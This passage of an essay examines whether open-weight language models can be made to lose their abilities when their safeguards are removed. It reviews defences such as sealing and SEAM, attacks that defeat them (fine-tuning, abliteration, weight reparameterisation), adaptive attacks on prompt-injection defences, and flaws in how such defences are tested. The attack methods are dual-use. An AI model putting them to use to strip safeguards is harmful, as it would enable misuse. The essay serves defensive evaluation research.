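gain in forbidden ability ≤ η · K · ‖g_S‖ + (terms of order η²)

Here g_S is the part of the attacker's gradient in directions relevant to the forbidden subject, and K limits how quickly the forbidden ability can change as the weights move. Sealing is supposed to make g_S short. The bound assumes that no other directions matter at first, and it covers only a single step. After that step the gates may start to open again, and the researchers found that an attack partly reversed the sealing.

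Their definition of a successful attack resembles the one for load-bearing safety, because the attacker has to both gain the forbidden ability and keep the model useful. In one experiment they tried to teach six models facts about invented authors, and recorded the highest score on those facts among attacked models that kept at least 90% of their usefulness. Sealing lowered this score from 50.1% to 27.9% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 50.8% to 3.8% for a 3-billion-parameter version. But the score rose from 53.7% to 86.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version, and stayed at about 98% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

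Sealing did better at keeping a 7-billion-parameter model from relearning dangerous biology. After an attack that preserved its usefulness, the model scored 35.0%, compared with 66.0% without a defence, though an older unlearning method did slightly better at 34.2%. Each result comes from a single run. In the one model where Li and colleagues measured the seals, they were also looser than the theory's ideal, with the average slope of the selected gates falling by only about a quarter.

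### Collapse instead of delay

None of these proofs refutes SEAM, the method that sets harmful and ordinary gradients against each other so that harmful training ruins the model. The February theorem shows how to restore the speed of training, but speed alone doesn't help an attacker whose training ruins the model. The theorem is relevant to SEAM's unlearning loss, though, because that loss is meant to prolong the attack. The October proof concerns guarantees based on missing information, and SEAM offers no such guarantee.

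Reparameterisation could still cause trouble for SEAM, because the angle between two gradients depends on how the weights are written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights form two groups, and that the harmful and ordinary gradients each have length 1 within each group. In one group they are strongly opposed, with a cosine of −0.9, and in the other they are slightly aligned, with a cosine of 0.1. Over all the weights, the cosine is

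(−0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = −0.4

If a rewriting divides the gradients in the first group by 10 and multiplies those in the second by 10, the cosine becomes

(−0.009 + 10) / 100.01 ≈ 0.10

The rewritten model gives the same answers as before, but harmful training no longer begins by damaging its ordinary abilities. No one knows whether this could happen to a real protected model. The available rewritings are limited, and the October experiments didn't include self-destructing models. A developer might be able to prevent it by opposing the gradients within every group separately. Any guarantee for SEAM would have to hold for every rewriting an attacker could make, and measuring a cosine on the released weights can't establish that.

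A guarantee of collapse also can't rule out the existence of a capable, unsafe version of the model. Wang and colleagues produced one by fine-tuning an undefended Llama 2, and the protected model has the same architecture, so the same weights would work in it. SEAM can at most make such weights hard to reach from the released ones, whether the attacker avoids the collapse or repairs the model afterwards. Proving that would require a lower bound on the work needed for every route, including edits such as abliteration that involve no training. The February theorem gives only an upper bound for one kind of defence.

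Whether collapse does more than delay an attacker therefore depends on why repair is slow. If a collapsed model is hard to repair because its loss has become very steep, an attacker may be able to restore the speed of training, as with SpecDef. If the collapse has destroyed knowledge, the attacker also needs data to relearn it, however fast the training. Wang and colleagues' single failed attempt at repair doesn't show which explanation is correct.

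## Whether the claim can be tested and refuted

No proof yet covers every way of stripping the safeguards from a self-destructing model, so confidence in load-bearing safety has to come from failed attempts to break it. A sceptic could object that no observation could then prove the idea wrong. Whether that is so depends on which claim the sceptic means, since people make two different claims about safety and ability.

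### A claim about one model and a claim about true values

A developer might claim that nobody who spends up to $1,000 can make a particular model unsafe without lowering its score by at least 20 points. Under the formal definition, this is refuted by a single unsafe version that is made for $1,000 or less and loses fewer than 20 points. Failed attacks never prove the claim, but most general claims in science can't be proved either, and they are still falsifiable.

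The other claim is that an AI's values, if they were truly aligned with ours, would be inseparable from its intelligence. If an attacker removes a model's values and the model stays as intelligent as before, a supporter can answer that its values were never truly aligned. If the supporter gives this answer every time, no altered model can count against the claim, which has become a definition of "truly aligned". This definition doesn't help a developer predict whether a new model's values can be removed without reducing its intelligence, because the developer can only apply it after somebody has tried to remove them.

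Inventors of defences usually make testable claims, and so do some of their critics. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, claim consistent protection for 500 steps. *Jailbreak-Tuning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, advises treating the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will serve any malicious purpose. One model that reliably lost its abilities along with its safeguards would be a counterexample.

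It is harder to find anyone who holds the inseparability claim in its pure form. In one online exchange about whether AI systems learn human values more easily than they gain abilities, a sceptic pointed out that jailbroken models don't suddenly become useless. The other commenter replied that they had never said otherwise and had meant only that values take less work to learn. The sceptic's observation is good evidence against inseparability, but it didn't refute the other commenter's claim.

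More often, people hold views that would add up to the unfalsifiable claim if combined. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that safety training teaches a model to refuse in familiar situations without teaching it the intended rule. That is a reasonable interpretation of jailbreaks, and a model that nobody could jailbreak would count against it. But someone who also believes that real values can't be removed can use it to dismiss every counterexample. *Sharp Left Turn discourse* describes a similar disagreement, in which optimists argue that an AI robustly motivated to be obedient will act on that motivation in many different situations, and pessimists ask whether the AI is robustly motivated at all. Settling this requires a way to check the motivation separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

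Research on jailbreaks shows how easily the inseparability claim could fit any result. A supporter could cite the large accuracy losses reported in *The Jailbreak Tax* as confirmation, and explain away the small losses that Zhu and colleagues found in the strongest models by saying that those models' values were only superficial. Defended this way, the claim doesn't predict whether losses will be large or small, so neither result can test it.

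The inseparability claim becomes testable if its supporters say in advance which models count as truly aligned. They could choose tests of good values, then let someone try to remove those values from a model that passes. If the model lost the values but kept its abilities, supporters would have to give up either the claim or their tests.

*Structural Value Alignment*, the untested proposal to retrain a model on its values each time it gains new abilities, goes part of the way. Its author lists five results that would count as failure:

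- The model's internal representations of values and of general abilities don't become more similar over successive rounds of training.
- The values don't last longer or generalise better than they do after standard training.
- The model behaves no better than an ordinary one in situations where acting on its values is costly.
- Its good behaviour comes from shortcuts instead of from its representation of other people's welfare.
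- Values and abilities become more entangled, but not in a way that matters for alignment.

This is more than most such proposals offer. However, none of the five involves removing the values and measuring what the model can still do, although the proposal's central prediction is that removing them would damage the model's abilities. The similarity measure can't replace that test, because values and abilities can share machinery without the abilities depending on the values.

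The developers' claim is also hard to refute if they claim only that load-bearing safety is possible, because after one defence is broken, the next might still work. Researchers can refute claims about individual models one at a time, or prove that a whole class of defences must fail, as Rosati and colleagues did for defences that raise the curvature by rewriting weights. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs the narrower claim that removing that model's safeguards would damage it.

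### Seven defences that hid the way in

Even a refutable claim is worth little if the people testing it use weak attacks. The best-known case comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find the changes by following a gradient, much as in training, but they adjust the image's pixels instead of the model's weights.

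*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers who knew everything about the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier safe. Suppose it rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees the image. Changing a brightness from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide which way to change the pixel. But changing the brightness to 0.56 does have an effect, and the images that fool the classifier still exist, so the attacker only needs another way to find them.

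One of the seven defences combined a more elaborate kind of rounding with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered images. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the inventors' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at 47%, so adding the rounding had made the classifier easier to fool. Another defence resized and padded images at random, and its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a stronger attack that lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

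The two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up under testing. The claims made for them were more modest, in one case only about 16% accuracy under a strong attack. This matters for the charge of unfalsifiability because the tests separated claims that were roughly true from claims that weren't.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. For instance, attacks that ignore the gradient may work better than attacks that use it, or an attack with no limits may still fail. Other researchers began to assume that a defence showing none of these signs was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the signs don't cover every case and so aren't a conclusive test.

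Two of these signs are also useful for open-weight models. Kuo and colleagues attacked models that had defences against fine-tuning, using two methods that need few resources and no fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, the success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences had probably made harmful fine-tuning harder without removing the harmful behaviour. These rates alone don't show how capable the models remained.

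An attack is also weak if it never produces a capable, unsafe model at any budget. Someone with an unlimited budget can always turn a protected model into one, if necessary by retraining it from scratch. Testers should therefore keep raising the budget until the attack succeeds, and report the budget it needed.

Researchers who defend language models against malicious prompts have been slow to learn from this history. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Against two of the defences, standard attacks succeeded as little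 as 1% of the time and adapted ones over 95%. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario they tried.

None of those 12 defences was meant to stop people from changing the weights, so their failure is only indirect evidence about load-bearing safety. But changing the weights gives an attacker more options than writing prompts does, and defences against it are harder to test. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, testers must search a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions, and they have many more settings to get wrong.

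### How a test becomes too easy

The inventor of a defence usually chooses the attacks used to test it, and tends to think of the ones it was built to stop. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends using attacks made without knowledge of the defence only as a sanity check. According to the paper, an attack designed for a particular defence should nearly always do much better than one that ignores it, so if the two do equally well, the designed attack was probably a poor one.

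Capability may be missing from the test or left undefined. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, notes that research on removing safeguards has mostly measured refusal rates, which say nothing about what the altered models can do. If researchers measure many abilities but don't say beforehand which ones count, they can find a loss by luck. Suppose they run 20 tests on a model that has lost nothing, and each has a 5% chance of showing an apparent drop. The chance that at least one does is

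1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Choosing the success threshold after seeing the results has a similar effect. Several attacks on SEAM fell just short of Wang and colleagues' 10% harmfulness threshold, and would have counted as successes with a threshold of 9%. Because either threshold is defensible, researchers should choose one before the experiment.

Testing only at the end of an attack can make a defence look much better than it is. In this invented example, a tester fine-tunes a protected model on harmful data for 500 steps:

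| Steps | Harmful requests fulfilled | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 70 |
| 100 | 35% | 69 |
| 200 | 80% | 66 |
| 300 | 85% | 48 |
| 500 | 85% | 27 |

An attacker who saves a copy after 200 steps has a harmful model that has lost only 4 points. The defence seems to have worked if the model is measured only at the end, when it has lost 43 points.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure models every 100 steps for this kind of reason. They found that models don't decline steadily and sometimes recover for a while. At each point they calculate

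score = safety × capability

and then combine the scores over the whole run. Safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong. Their aim is to find models that stay both safe and useful under attack, so they count a collapse as a failure. TAR came last of 11 models because it had lost so much ability.

Their score, which multiplies safety by capability, would be a poor measure of load-bearing safety. Suppose one attacked model answers 70% of the dangerous questions correctly and scores 0.65 for capability, while another can only guess and gets 25% on both. The first scores 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 and the second 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. These scores are almost the same, even though only the first model is useful to an attacker. A test of load-bearing safety should report the highest capability among all unsafe saved copies.

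Leaving repair out of a test has much the same effect as testing at the wrong time. An attacker who has broken a model can try to repair it with further training. Zloczower and colleagues argue that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues.

A developer can do any of these things in good faith. Together they explain how researchers can report many successes but agree little about what works, which Hossain and colleagues call a "crisis" of evaluation. *Open Technical Problems* warns that without common tests, developers also have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

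### The comparison with cryptography

A defender of load-bearing safety could reply that cryptography has the same weakness, yet people don't call its security unfalsifiable. Nobody has proved that the ciphers protecting bank payments are unbreakable. People trust them because experts have tried to break them and failed.

This answers the charge of unfalsifiability well, because a claim can be unproved, open to refutation and still worth relying on. But how much to rely on it depends on the quality of the failed attempts to refute it, and the comparison is much less favourable on that point.

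Cryptographers define security precisely. As Nasr and colleagues explain, a typical definition covers every possible attacker whose computing power stays within a stated limit, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet. It also specifies what counts as a break, so experts rarely have to argue about whether one has occurred. But to break a model's safeguards, an attacker has to produce something "harmful" and "capable", and both are matters of judgment. Rando and colleagues conclude that, for models meant to resist fine-tuning, it is hard even to measure whether an attacker has taught the model something new or damaged its usefulness.

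Ciphers have also had far more scrutiny than defences for open-weight models. The US government chose the cipher AES through an open international competition and adopted it in 2001, so people have been publicly trying to break it for 25 years. Most defences for open-weight models are less than three years old, and few outsiders have tested them.

Ciphers and defences for open weights also differ in their margin of safety. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all at a trillion keys per second would take around ten billion billion years. Tests of defences for open weights often stop after a few hundred training steps. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on attacks needing too much computation to be practical, but they don't think a few days on ordinary AI chips is enough to meet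 that standard.

Athalye and colleagues go further and argue that it isn't meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. They consider two defences equally robust even if one takes a second to break and the other takes ten. Taken literally, this would rule out load-bearing safety, which always assumes a limit on the attacker's budget. That standard is too strict for open weights, because no defence could meet it there and misusers do respond to cost. But the objection is a good reason for developers to base the budget they assume on what real attackers could spend, not on what was convenient to test.

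Perhaps the deepest difference is that a cipher has a secret key and an open-weight model does not. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, which only legitimate users have. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, so its protection has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones by the changes themselves. Cryptographers have no long record of success at that task.

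### A test that a developer could fail

Athalye and colleagues recommend specific claims that others can check. For load-bearing safety, a developer might publish a claim like this one before anyone runs an attack (the numbers are invented):

*Starting from the released weights, nobody who spends up to $50,000 can make a version that fulfils at least half of a sealed list of harmful requests and keeps more than 60% of the original's margin over guessing on any of six named tests. Fine-tuning the model on ten named harmless tasks keeps it safe and lowers none of the six scores by more than 2 points.*

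The budget is in dollars because the other units researchers use to measure attacks, such as steps, examples or hours, are hard to compare. It covers both removing the safeguards and repairing the model, including data and labour. Testers should report separately what it cost to find a successful attack and what it would cost to repeat it. If finding the attack took $40,000 of failed trials but repeating it takes $200, then once somebody shares the method, anyone can repeat it for $200.

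The claim allows any kind of modification, including ones that involve no training. It needs one exception, because an attacker could overwrite all the weights with those of an unprotected model, which would reveal nothing about the defence. The rules should therefore say what testers may borrow from other models. Banning all borrowing would make the test too easy for the developer to pass, since real attackers can train on another model's answers.

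The six tests should include long practical tasks as well as exam questions. The claim requires a large loss on every test, so it also covers misusers who need only one skill, if the tests include that skill. Testers should save copies of the model throughout each attack and judge the developer by the most capable unsafe copy. They should also attack an unprotected version of the same model in the same way. If that version loses just as much ability, the loss comes from the attack rather than the defence.

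People with no stake in the defence should run the attacks, with full knowledge of how it works and a reward for breaking it. If they all fail, the result is informative but limited. Suppose that a share p of similar teams would succeed. The chance that n teams all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 teams independently had a 14% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them would fail is about 5%. So even after 20 failures, the true success rate could realistically be about one team in seven. The failures are even weaker evidence about attackers with ideas that none of the 20 teams had.

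The result also needs a date, because $50,000 buys a longer attack each year as computing gets cheaper, and new methods of attack appear. Outsiders should repeat the test at regular intervals, and the developer should publish every result.

The clearest refutation would be a capable, harmful model, which nobody should publish, though a trusted third party could check it privately. Researchers could also start with a harmless stand-in. *The Jailbreak Tax*, for example, trained models to refuse maths questions. A developer could try to make that refusal load-bearing and invite anyone to remove it without damaging the model. Maths answers are easy to mark, and anyone who succeeded could publish the resulting model without risk. This fits Rando and colleagues' advice to work on small, well-defined problems first, though they warn that even the simplest such problem for image classifiers remains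 largely unsolved after a decade. If the method failed on maths, that would be a strong reason to doubt it, although success wouldn't show that it works for dangerous requests.

Under these rules, a single version refutes the claim if it meets the stated conditions and a second team can reproduce it within the budget. The developer may then fix the weakness, but the fixed model is a new model with a new claim, and the testers have to start again with full knowledge of the fix.
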